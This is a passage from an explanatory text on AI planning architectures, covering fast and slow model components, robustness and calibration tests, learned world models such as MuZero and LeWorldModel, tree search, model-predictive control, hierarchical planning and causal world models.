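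Roboticists combined fast and slow units in one network long before they had language models. Taniguchi and colleagues describe the multiple timescale recurrent network, in which every unit has a time constant τ. At each step, a unit keeps a fraction 1 − 1/τ of its old value and takes the remaining 1/τ from its new input. A unit with τ = 2 replaces half of its value at every step, and one with τ = 50 replaces only 2%. After training on a robot's movements, the fast units held short pieces of movement and the slow units held the order in which to combine them. The training did not specify this division, so a difference in speed can produce some of the specialisation that Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie's modules did not develop through competition.

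The large network in Helix or GR00T N1 is a second fast part that runs less often than the smaller one. It answers in one pass without searching through alternatives, so it is not a slow part in the sense used so far. It sets the aim and the smaller network carries it out, whereas in the commuter's case the fast part proposes actions and the slow part examines them.

Timing is the best argument for the split, since a controller that acts 200 times a second has 5 milliseconds for each movement. Evidence that the split also makes robots more capable is weaker. On a real humanoid robot, NVIDIA reported an average success rate of 76.8% for GR00T N1 and 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, a smaller controller without a large vision-language model. The two systems differed in size, training data and structure, so the result does not isolate the effect of using two networks. A cleaner test would compare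 the two-network system with a single network that has the same total number of parameters, trained on the same data and run on the same hardware.

### How a bad fast part shows itself

Average accuracy on separate questions can hide faults that matter a great deal when other components rely on the answers. Simple changes to the input reveal some of them. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tasks, a model rates the priority of a support ticket by a stated rule. The rule starts from the urgency of the issue and adds one point if the customer is angry and one if the customer is a large company, so an angry enterprise customer who wants an email address changed scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across different wordings of the same rule. Antunes and colleagues cite a comparison by Rafe and Das in which swapping the labels "yes" and "no" between two descriptions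 changed about half of Jev's answers.

Reordering the options affects a model's answers more than its average accuracy suggests. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), two versions of Jev kept nearly the same accuracy across eight presentations of the same questions, but the set of questions they failed grew by 27.3% to 28.5% because they lost some correct answers and gained others. Antunes and colleagues designed a network that removes this fault. Every option occupies the same position in the input and is processed without access to the others, and a small extra layer then compares the options without any information about their order, so the order cannot affect the result. This protects only against reordering, and they note that a short, natural addition to the state might still flip an answer.

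Another useful test is to delete the fact that decides the answer. Sharma and colleagues removed the customer's type from the tickets, so that two priority levels fitted equally well. A calibrated model should then split its probability between the two, as the Kev models did, giving each level between 0.28 and 0.51. Jev put an average of 0.89 on its top level. Madrid-García saw a similar weakness in medical questions, where Jev seldom chose "I don't know" when that was correct. This overconfidence matters most in an unfamiliar setting, because an arbiter that relies on the fast part's confidence will not call the slow part.

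An underconfident model can also be expensive. Suppose that missing a phishing email costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. Flagging an email is then worthwhile when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of phishing, so the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In Sharma and colleagues' phishing test, Jev usually picked the right answer but gave honest mail a little too much probability of being phishing. Nearly all of the honest mail stayed above 4.8%, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails. On ticket priority, too, acting on Jev's probabilities cost about twice as much as taking its top answer. For the weaker Kev models with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, using the probabilities saved money. Designers therefore have to check the probabilities against the actual costs, because a model's accuracy doesn't show whether using them will save money.

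The most revealing test is to have the model carry out whole tasks, where each action affects the situation it faces next. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, Decision-2.0-Vega, Jev and the language model Qwen3.5-9B all chose correctly on 67.8% of single steps taken from recordings of other agents, but they completed only 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of whole tasks, respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate. Each recorded step starts from a sensible situation regardless of the model's previous answer, but a wrong step in a live task can lead to a situation that may be unlike anything in the recordings. Some tasks were also harder for every model, and the four smallest decision models completed at most 3.1%.

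Deußer and colleagues found that Jev completed 35% of a set of household tasks described in text and 21% of a set of simple navigation missions, and that it often repeated an action that had just had no effect. In FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into holes, Jev almost never moved away from the goal to get around a hole. The open language model Qwen3.8-27B had the same problem. Detours often begin with a step away from the goal. If the fast part gives such steps almost no probability, it will not propose them, and the slow part will find the detour only if it also generates its own candidates.

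## Giving the slow part a world model to search

The slow part chooses between options by using a world model to predict where each one leads. People can write a world model as exact rules, a network can learn one from data, or a program can compute consequences by manipulating symbols. These approaches take different amounts of work to build and lead to different mistakes.

### Rules that people already know

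Board games are the easiest case because their rules are a perfect world model. A short program can compute the next chess position from the current one and a move without error. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that started with the rules of chess, shogi or Go and no examples of human play. Its fast part is a single network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move, along with a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The network learned from games AlphaZero played against itself.

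Training AlphaZero took a lot of computation even though it had the exact rules. It used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate games and 64 second-generation chips to train the network. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours. It then lost none of 100 games against Stockfish. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but its network picked out the few continuations worth examining.

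### A learned hidden state

A machine that plans a drive has to learn a model of city traffic because nobody can write down the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which searches much as AlphaZero does but without being given the rules. MuZero turns an observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a *hidden state*, a list of numbers with no meaning assigned in advance. For each move it considers, it computes a new hidden state and predicts what the search needs, such as which moves look promising and how good the position is. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and achieved the best results to that point on Atari games.

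MuZero's hidden state only has to support these predictions, so it can leave out everything else on the screen, but this ties the model to the rewards it learned from. A commuter's model that learned only to predict travel times might not include which streets have a bakery, and the commuter would then have to retrain it before using it to find one.

Dreamer, another well-known family of systems, also learns to predict hidden states. But *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) explains that such systems train a policy on imagined experience and then run the policy alone. If the bridge closes after training, the machine does not search for another route, even though its world model could have helped it find one.

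### Predicting a summary of the scene

Yann LeCun wants machines to learn world models mainly by observation, without rewards. One way is to predict future video frames pixel by pixel, but many details, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, are unpredictable. Dawid and LeCun (2023) add in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that a network forced to make a single prediction learns the average of all the possible futures. If half the cars at a fork go left and half go right, the network would predict a car driving straight into the barrier between the two roads.

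LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An *encoder* turns each observation into a fairly short list of numbers, its *representation*, and a *predictor* estimates the representation of the next observation. The encoder can leave out whatever the predictor cannot predict. In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss the same idea in science. The gas law predicts pressure from temperature without tracking any molecule.

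The main danger in training a JEPA is *collapse*. If the encoder gives every image the same representation, the predictor is always right and the model is useless. Maes and colleagues' LeWorldModel, released in March 2026, prevents this with a training loss that has only two terms:

loss = ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(*Z*)

Here *z*ₜ₊₁ is the representation of the next image and *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ is the prediction made from the current representation and action. The second term projects a batch of representations *Z* onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the resulting values if they do not follow a bell curve. If the encoder gave every image the same representation, the values along each direction would all be equal, and the penalty would be large. The weight λ, normally 0.1, is the only setting that needs tuning.

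LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, and a single graphics processor can train it in a few hours. It describes each image with 192 numbers and makes a complete plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a rival that uses a large pretrained image network. Its prediction error rose sharply when objects in a test video suddenly jumped to new positions, but much less when an object changed colour, which suggests that the model had learned more about movement than about appearance. It did worse than its rivals at navigating between two rooms, the simplest of the four tasks, possibly because the task had too little variety for the bell-curve term to work well.

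Models of this kind can also drop the wrong details. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on videos of real robot arms in many different rooms. A room hardly changes during a video, so it is easy to predict, whereas the arm's movement depends on the actions. The encoder kept information about the room and discarded information about the arm, and planning failed completely. Zhang and colleagues solved this by also training a network to infer the action taken between two successive representations.

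Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a larger model that first learns from video and then learns to predict the effects of a robot's actions. The second stage needs varied data. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) says that the quality of a world model depends greatly on the range of states, actions and results in its training data. He calls a model that predicts the effects of actions a causal model, but predicting the next state well on recorded data does not guarantee correct predictions for actions missing from that data.

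### Programs and symbols

A world model can also consist of symbols and exact operations on them. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, proves geometry theorems with a language model and a deduction engine. The engine derives everything that follows from the known facts. If these facts don't include the conclusion, the language model suggests adding a point or a line to the diagram, and the engine tries again. The engine's deductions are correct even if a suggestion is useless.

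François Chollet, an AI researcher, advocates *program search*, in which a machine looks for a short program that reproduces a few examples. Suppose the examples turn 3 into 7 and 5 into 11. "Add 4" fits only the first example, while "double it and add 1" fits both. Running a program shows exactly what it does, so the machine can reject wrong candidates with certainty. But with 50 possible operations there are 50⁵, or 312.5 million, five-step programs. Chollet therefore wants neural networks to suggest which programs to try first. Someone also has to choose the operations and turn the problem into symbols, which is much harder for a camera image than for a geometry problem.

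| World model | Examples | What it costs | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules | AlphaZero | Someone must know the rules exactly | The real task departs from the rules |
| Learned hidden state | MuZero, Dreamer | Training with rewards for the task | It lacks facts that another task needs |
| Abstract representation | V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel | Varied recordings of actions and their results | It drifts over many steps or drops something important |
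| Programs and symbols | AlphaGeometry, program search | Hand-chosen operations and a translation into symbols | A needed operation is missing, or there are too many candidates |

### Tree search

Game programs have long combined a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which scores positions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. For decades the standard search method was *minimax*, which tries all the moves and assumes that the opponent will give the best reply. *Monte Carlo tree search*, introduced in 2006, tries only a sample of the moves and worked much better in Go. AlphaZero uses a version of it with the following steps.

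1. Starting from the current position, the program chooses the move with the highest score under the rule given below. It uses the world model to get the resulting position, chooses again there, and continues until it reaches a position that the network has not evaluated.
2. The network gives that position a value and a probability for each possible move.
3. The program goes back along the path. It adds one to each move's visit count and includes the new value in the move's average, reversing the sign on alternate moves because a good position for one player is bad for the other.
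4. After a fixed number of these *simulations*, the program plays the move with the most visits.

Silver and colleagues describe the rule for choosing moves in words. It favours moves with a high value, a high probability and few visits. The usual formula, from AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, is

score = *Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the probability that the network gave it (its *prior*), *n* is the number of visits to the move and *N* is the number of visits to all the moves in that position. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores.

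Suppose there are two moves and *c* is 1. Move A has a prior of 0.8, but every simulation of it returns a value of 0.1. Move B has a prior of 0.2, and every simulation of it returns 0.7. An unvisited move has *Q* = 0, and the first visit goes to the move with the higher prior.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | A |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.28 | A |
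| 4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | A |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.40 | A |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.45 | B |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.94 | B |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.76 | B |

A's score falls as its visits increase, so the search eventually tries B and finds that it is better. After 20 simulations A has 5 visits and B has 15, and the program plays B although its fast part rated A much higher. A's score rises while the search visits B, so simulation 25 tries A again.

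The search needs a fast part that is not overconfident. If B's prior were 0.01, its first visit would come on simulation 261. With a prior of 0.001, it would come after roughly 12,000 simulations, far more than the 800 per move that AlphaZero used during training. With an overconfident model such as Gemma, the search would therefore try almost no alternatives. AlphaZero reduced this problem during training by adding random noise to the priors for the first move of each search.

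Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging the network's estimates also reduces the effect of its errors on the search. Suppose five positions all have a true value of 0, and the network estimates them at 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The estimates average 0, which is correct, but a minimax search that can choose among the positions returns 0.3, the largest error.

### Model-predictive control

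Tree search suits games, which have a limited list of moves. A steering wheel can turn to any angle, so planning a drive with tree search would mean dividing those angles into a list. Since the 1950s, engineers have used predictive models to control machines, a method called *model-predictive control*. LeCun uses it as the slow part of the machine he proposed in 2022.

LeCun's design has a perception module that estimates the state of the world, a world model, and an actor that proposes actions. A cost module scores each state by how undesirable it is. Part of this module is fixed, such as a penalty for a flat battery, and a trained part, the *critic*, predicts future costs, much as AlphaZero's value estimate predicts the result of a game. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a *configurator* adjusts the other modules to the task.

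The machine can act in two ways. In *Mode-1*, which LeCun compares to System 1, the perception module turns an observation *x* into a state *s*[0] = Enc(*x*), and a policy turns the state into an action, *a*[0] = *A*(*s*[0]), without needing the world model. *Mode-2*, which LeCun compares to System 2, works as follows.

1. Perceive: the perception module estimates the current state *s*[0].
2. Propose: the actor suggests a sequence of actions *a*[0], *a*[1], …, *a*[*T*].
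3. Predict: the world model computes each next state in turn, *s*[*t*+1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*]).
4. Score: the cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states.
5. Revise: the actor changes the sequence to lower the total cost, and the machine repeats the prediction and scoring until it has a good plan.
6. Act: the machine carries out only the first action, or the first few.
7. Repeat: it stores the states and costs in memory, observes the new situation and plans again.

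LeCun's machine differs from classical control mainly by learning its world model and part of its cost. LeCun prefers to revise plans with gradients, which measure how a small change to each action would change the cost. *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (LeCun, 2022) also lists tree search as an option, so the two search procedures are not strict alternatives.

LeWorldModel plans with the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly samples plans and uses the best ones to guide the next samples. Suppose a robot has to move a cube 10 cm to the right in two pushes, and its world model predicts that a push of *a* cm moves the cube *a* cm. The planner tries four random plans, (2, 1), (6, 3), (4, 7) and (8, 5), and scores each by the squared distance between the cube's predicted position and the target. The plans would move the cube 3, 9, 11 and 13 cm, so their scores are 49, 1, 1 and 9. The planner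 keeps the two plans with the lowest scores and averages them to get (5, 5), which is predicted to reach the target exactly. A real planner would sample many more plans around that average and repeat the process several times.

The robot then makes the first push. The table is rough, so the camera shows that the cube moved only 4 cm. The robot plans again from 4 cm, so the mistake does not carry over into the next plan. But the world model still leaves out friction, and LeCun's machine would have to correct it by comparing the model's predictions with what happened.

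LeCun's machine can use Mode-2 for only one task at a time because it has a single world model, while several Mode-1 policies can run at once. But Mode-2 can cope with some changes that would break a habit. LeCun argues that giving a machine an objective is more robust than programming its behaviour, because the machine can find another way to the objective when conditions change. In *Learning Abstractions*, he describes planning for a situation that a person has never faced as what psychologists call System 2. Both claims assume that the world model's predictions still hold in the new situation.

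### Errors that add up

A planner feeds each prediction into the next one, so small mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and one mistake spoils the rest of the prediction, it gets all 20 steps of a plan right about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰) and all 40 steps of a longer one about 45% of the time. This is a rough guide, because real errors can be smaller or cancel out. Planning again after every few actions helps because each new plan starts from an observation. It helps less when a choice now depends on events far ahead, as when the commuter has to choose a turn ten minutes before reaching the river.

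*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly LeWorldModel gets worse as the goal gets farther away. In Push-T, a simulated task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, LeWorldModel succeeded 94.0% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away in a recording, 52.7% at 50 steps and 18.0% at 75 steps. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with distance, so the planner has to search a much larger space using inaccurate predictions.

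Detours cause a separate problem. LeWorldModel scores a plan by the distance between its representations of the predicted final state and a picture of the goal. A robot that has to put a cup on a shelf must first reach away from the shelf to pick up the cup, which makes the score worse if the planner looks only a short way ahead. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta, New York University, Mila and Brown University, reports that V-JEPA 2 never managed to pick up an object and place it elsewhere when given only a picture of the goal. Jev also had trouble with detours in FrozenLake.

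### Search finds the model's mistakes

A planner also tends to choose plans that its world model is wrong about. Suppose the commuter's map contains 1,000 routes that all take 30 minutes, and its estimates are typically off by 2 minutes in either direction. The fastest-looking route will appear to take about 23.5 minutes, because the planner picks the route whose time the map underestimates most. With only 10 routes, the best would appear to take about 27 minutes. A longer search can therefore improve a plan's estimated outcome without improving its actual outcome.

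The errors need not be random, either. If a typo on the map gives a slow lane a travel time of 30 seconds, the planner will send the car down that lane whenever it is near the route. A network's errors tend to be largest for actions that are rare in its training data, and a search that can try any action will reach them. Testing the model on recorded drives will not reveal these errors, because the recordings contain the sort of actions it learned from. Designers should also carry out the plans the search chooses and compare the results with the predictions.

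### Planning at several levels

To plan further ahead, LeCun proposes planning at several levels of detail. A driver can predict a car's path for the next few seconds from the steering and pedals. Over half an hour, traffic lights and other drivers make the exact path unpredictable, but the driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive. LeCun's proposed system therefore stacks JEPAs, with the lower level predicting a short way ahead in detail and the upper level predicting further ahead in less detail.

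The upper level plans first. It searches over *macro-actions*, each standing for a series of ordinary actions, and finds a short sequence that leads to the goal. The first state it predicts becomes a *subgoal*, and the lower level searches for ordinary actions that reach it. In the commuter's case, the upper level might choose a roundabout near the ring road, and the lower level would work out how to drive there.

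This shortens the chain of predictions. If an upper-level model could predict ten steps ahead at once with 95% accuracy, two predictions would cover 20 steps and both be right about 90% of the time. It also leaves fewer options to search. Ten junctions with three possible turns each give 59,049 routes. If the driver already knows a halfway point to aim for, there are only 3⁵ routes to that point and 3⁵ from there to the end, or 486 in all. A subgoal can also turn a detour into two direct trips, first to the cup and then to the shelf.

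The Meta team tested the idea by adding a second level to V-JEPA 2 and running the model with and without it on a real robot arm. Each version had to reach a goal shown in a single picture, with five attempts at each arrangement.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, one level | V-JEPA 2, two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

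The lower level had the same design and training data in both versions, so the gain came from the extra level. The two-level planner also compares reasonably well with large trained policies such as π0.5-DROID, which placed the cup 68% of the time and the box 36%, although that policy received its goals in words and learned from much more data. The planner's failures were mostly near misses or errors in judging depth. In simulation, adding a second level above DINO-WM raised success at Push-T from 17% to 61% with goals 75 steps away. Adding one to a third world model raised success from 44% to 83% on the longest routes through mazes that were not in its training data.

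Caselli and colleagues, however, found that a second level can make planning worse. When they added an upper level to an unchanged LeWorldModel, success on Push-T fell from 52.7% to 38.7% at 50 steps and from 18.0% to 15.3% at 75 steps. When they replaced the upper level's subgoals with states from a successful recording, the lower level succeeded 73.3% of the time at 50 steps, so most of the failures came from the subgoals.

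With the recorded actions, the upper level's predicted states differed from the recorded ones by 0.081 at the subgoal and 0.216 at the goal. With the actions the search chose, the error fell to 0.011 at the goal but rose to 0.347 at the subgoal. The model predicted that the search's macro-actions would end almost exactly at the goal, closer than it predicted for the recorded actions, which had actually reached it. To get there, the search's macro-actions went through a subgoal that was little use to the lower level.

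Keeping the search close to macro-actions from the training recordings raised success to 48.7% at 50 steps and 32.7% at 75. When the planner also made one list of subgoals at the start and kept to it, success rose to 64.0% at 50 steps but fell to 22.0% at 75. The Meta team had also used the range of macro-actions in its training data to limit the search. Limiting the search this way makes it more reliable but steers it towards actions like those in the training data, which may be a serious handicap in an unfamiliar setting.

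Caselli and colleagues think LeWorldModel's small size may partly explain why their results differed from the Meta team's. Another possible reason is that they trained the upper level separately, on LeWorldModel's fixed representations. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained all the levels together and let each learn its own representation. In their AntMaze test, a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze using images. The standard single-level LeWorldModel succeeded 18% of the time, while versions with two, three and four levels succeeded 39%, 73% and 63% of the time. The three-level version also used less computation for planning than the single-level one.

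The upper levels kept the robot's position and lost most of the detail about its legs. This gave the planner a better measure of distance, since position matters more than leg posture in a maze. But using the upper levels only to measure distance, while planning every step at the lowest level, gave at most 31%, so most of the gain also required planning with subgoals.

Results on other tasks were weaker. On Push-T, the two-level version did at least as well as LeWorldModel, but the three-level version did badly, probably because many recordings were too short to train the top level. The upper levels dropped details only where some parts of the scene changed at least twice as fast as others, as the robot's legs do compared with its position. In the tasks that involved moving objects by hand or gripper, the speeds were closer together and the upper levels kept nearly all the details.

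Zhang and colleagues also planned movements for real robot arms, but only on recorded videos. They compared the planner's gripper path with the path a human operator had taken. The two-level version followed the human path more closely than LeWorldModel did. Because no robot carried out the plans, the comparison does not show what happens when the gripper slips and the robot has to plan again.

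## Making the world model causal

Some researchers propose using causal models to reduce a planner's mistakes about actions missing from its training data. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that an agent able to cope with enough changes must have learned such a model in some form. But in other researchers' tests on real data, ordinary predictors usually did better than causal ones in new settings.

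### Seeing and intervening

A *structural causal model* has one equation for each variable. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, write it in this form:

*V*ᵢ ← *f*ᵢ(pa(*V*ᵢ), *U*ᵢ)

Here pa(*V*ᵢ) are the *parents* of *V*ᵢ, the variables that directly cause it. *U*ᵢ represents unobserved influences, and the function *f*ᵢ is the *mechanism* that produces *V*ᵢ. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects.

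An *intervention* changes some of the mechanisms from outside and leaves the rest unchanged. The simplest kind, written do(*X* = *x*), deletes the equation for *X* and holds *X* at *x*. A *soft* intervention replaces the equation with a different one, as when a city changes how it times its traffic lights.

In the earlier example of the commuter's radio, heavy traffic causes both the announcement and the late arrival. Suppose traffic is heavy on 30% of evenings. The radio announces heavy traffic on 90% of those evenings and, by mistake, on 10% of the others. The commuter gets home late on 80% of the heavy evenings and 10% of the others. In the records, the commuter was late on 66% of evenings with an announcement and 13% of evenings without one.

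A model of these correlations predicts lateness quite well from the radio. But silence goes with punctuality only as long as nobody interferes with the radio, so the model would wrongly predict a 13% chance of being late if someone switched the radio off. Switching it off removes only the mechanism that leads from traffic to announcement. The other two mechanisms still hold, so the probability of being late remains 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

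Goyal and Bengio make the same contrast with two equations. Physicists expect *E* = *mc*² to hold no matter what else changes. A formula that sets each year's GDP at 1.05 times the previous year's, plus noise, may fit one growing country's data but fail when conditions change.

### Few variables, sparse links, local changes

Many models can fit the same training data, so every learning method needs some preference among them, called an *inductive bias*. Several of the new biases Goyal and Bengio propose concern causes.

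Some researchers want the model's variables to be high-level ones that play a causal role, of the sort people can usually put into words, such as "the bridge is closed" or "traffic is heavy." A single pixel in a camera image rarely causes anything a driver cares about.

They also want the dependencies to be sparse, so that each mechanism depends on only a few variables, much as a function in a program takes a few arguments. Ten yes/no variables have 1,024 combinations, and a full table of their probabilities needs 1,023 numbers. If each variable has at most two parents, it needs at most four numbers, so 40 are enough for all ten. The mechanisms should also be reusable. A red light affects every car the same way, so a machine should learn its effect once.

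They add the assumption that Bengio illustrated with the sunglasses, that a change in distribution usually comes from interventions on a few mechanisms.

If these assumptions hold, a machine in a new city has only a few mechanisms to relearn. It can also predict what happens in a combination it has never seen, such as a closed bridge on a snowy evening, by applying two mechanisms it learned separately. If many mechanisms changed at once, the assumptions fail and the machine has little advantage.

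Goyal and Bengio call such biases "training data in disguise". They expect the advantage to shrink when a machine has a very large amount of real data, so they suggest looking for it where only a few examples of the new distribution are available.

### Nine numbers or ninety-nine

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, measured the advantage in about the smallest possible case. There are two variables, each with 10 possible values, and *A* causes *B*. Two factorisations describe their joint distribution exactly:

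*P*(*A*, *B*) = *P*(*A*) · *P*(*B* | *A*)

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *P*(*B*) · *P*(*A* | *B*)

If *A* causes *B* and each has ten possible values, the causal factorisation is *P*(*A*)*P*(*B* | *A*). It needs 9 numbers for *P*(*A*), because the ten probabilities must add up to 1, and another 9 for *P*(*B* | *A*) at each value of *A*, for a total of 99. The reverse factorisation, *P*(*B*)*P*(*A* | *B*), also needs 99. With enough data from one distribution, both fit equally well, and no test on that distribution can show which variable is the cause.

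If the distribution of *A* changes but the mechanism from *A* to *B* stays the same, the causal factorisation has to relearn the 9 numbers in *P*(*A*) and can keep the 90 in *P*(*B* | *A*). In the reverse factorisation, *P*(*B*) changes because it is a sum over the values of *A*, weighted by *P*(*A*). *P*(*A* | *B*) changes too, because by Bayes' rule it equals *P*(*A*) · *P*(*B* | *A*) / *P*(*B*). The reverse factorisation therefore has to relearn all 99 numbers.

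Bengio and colleagues illustrate the direction of causation with rain and umbrellas. The example needs only two values for each variable. Suppose a dry season gives way to a wet one.

| Probability | Dry season | Wet season |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Open umbrella when it rains | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Open umbrella when it is dry | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Open umbrella overall | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Rain, given an open umbrella | 0.69 | 0.93 |
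| Rain, given a closed umbrella | 0.03 | 0.14 |

When the season changes, a machine that stores the first three rows has to correct one number, while a machine that stores the last three has to correct all of its numbers.

Bengio and colleagues trained both factorisations on a large sample, changed *P*(*A*) at random, and let each adapt to new examples one step at a time. They ran this 10,000 times, with 100 random changes to each of 100 training distributions, and scored the models on 10,000 test examples from the new distribution. The causal factorisation adapted faster. The gap was widest during the first 10 to 20 examples, and with plenty of data from the new distribution, both reached the same score.

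They also used the speed of adaptation to discover which variable is the cause. The learner holds a belief *p* that *A* causes *B*. After each change it lets both factorisations adapt to a few examples and records the likelihood *L* that each one gave to those examples as they arrived. It then adjusts *p* to lower

−log[*p* · *L*(*A*→*B*) + (1 − *p*) · *L*(*B*→*A*)]

which moves *p* towards the factorisation that adapted better. The learner doesn't have to know what changed, only that something did. Engineers usually treat shifts in their data as a nuisance, but here every shift is evidence about causes.

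The size of the advantage depends on which mechanism changes. If *P*(*B* | *A*) had changed for every value of *A*, instead of *P*(*A*), a model with the causal factorisation would have had to relearn 90 of its 99 numbers. The method assumes that a change affects only one or a few mechanisms, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to verify directly.

### What an agent must know to cope with shifts

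Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent cannot cope with a wide enough range of new settings without causal knowledge, whatever other inductive biases it has.

In their set-up, a causal model links the variables of an environment. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a known utility function scores the result. The agent's *regret*, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The environment can undergo *local interventions* or random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing its value, adding 2 to it or swapping yes and no.

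If an agent makes the best decision after every such shift, an outsider who knows only its decisions can work out the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the outsider recovers an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to compute good decisions after any of these shifts.

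The proof looks for the point at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent loses 1 point if it gets wet and 0.3 if it carries an umbrella, so it should carry one when the chance of rain is above 0.3. An outsider tells it that somebody will make it rain with probability *q* and will otherwise leave the weather alone. The agent starts to carry the umbrella when *q* reaches 0.125. If the natural chance of rain is *p*, then 0.125 + 0.875*p* = 0.3, so the outsider can work out that *p* = 0.2 without seeing any weather. If the agent still switches at 0.125 when a barometer is forced to a low reading, the barometer doesn't affect the rain.

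Richens and Everitt ran this kind of recovery on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one yes/no decision and two hidden yes/no variables. The theorem depends on several assumptions.

- The agent must do well after local interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe.
- Its decision must not affect the environment. Diagnosing a scan fits this condition, but driving a car does not. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later proof for decisions that do affect it.
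- The best decision must depend on the distribution. An agent for which one decision is always best needs to know nothing.
- The shifts must be interventions on existing variables. Changes in how somebody selected the data, or the arrival of new variables, are outside the theorem.

The agent is also told what shift has occurred. This strengthens the conclusion because it then also covers agents that cope without being told, which could ignore the information.

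Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge the patients' risks well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The theorem also implies that if the training data are not enough to determine whether *A* causes *B* or *B* causes *A*, no learning algorithm can produce an agent that handles all the shifts. Data from a single distribution are usually not enough, as the two factorisations showed.

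### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked the same question about new goals in an unchanged environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

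Let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. An outsider who can query the agent's policy with different goals can produce an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.05 for goals with 201. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its success rate on very long goals is within a fixed fraction of the best possible.

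Each query is an either/or goal. For example, the outsider could ask the commuter's machine to turn right at the petrol station on ten evenings and find the road clear either on at most *k* of them or on more than *k*. The machine must commit to one option with its first action. If it chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7, it is acting as though the road is clear about 70% of the time.

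Agents that pursue only one-step goals do not need a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the environment's transition probabilities.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound with 51 steps and a δ of 0.1 is 0.021, about twice the probability itself. An agent could therefore be that competent without knowing that the bridge sometimes closes.

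They tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals of every length, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as agents could handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. Later papers have relaxed other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole state, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives separate guarantees for each transition, because real agents are not equally good at everything.

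Reaching new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. For example, if traffic and radio announcements always change in the same time step, an agent that knows what follows from each action can plan a route to any destination without knowing which of the two causes the other. If somebody tampers with the radio, however, the agent will need to know which is the cause. An agent's ability to reach every address in a city therefore doesn't show that it could cope if the city changed.

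### Why no separate module is necessary

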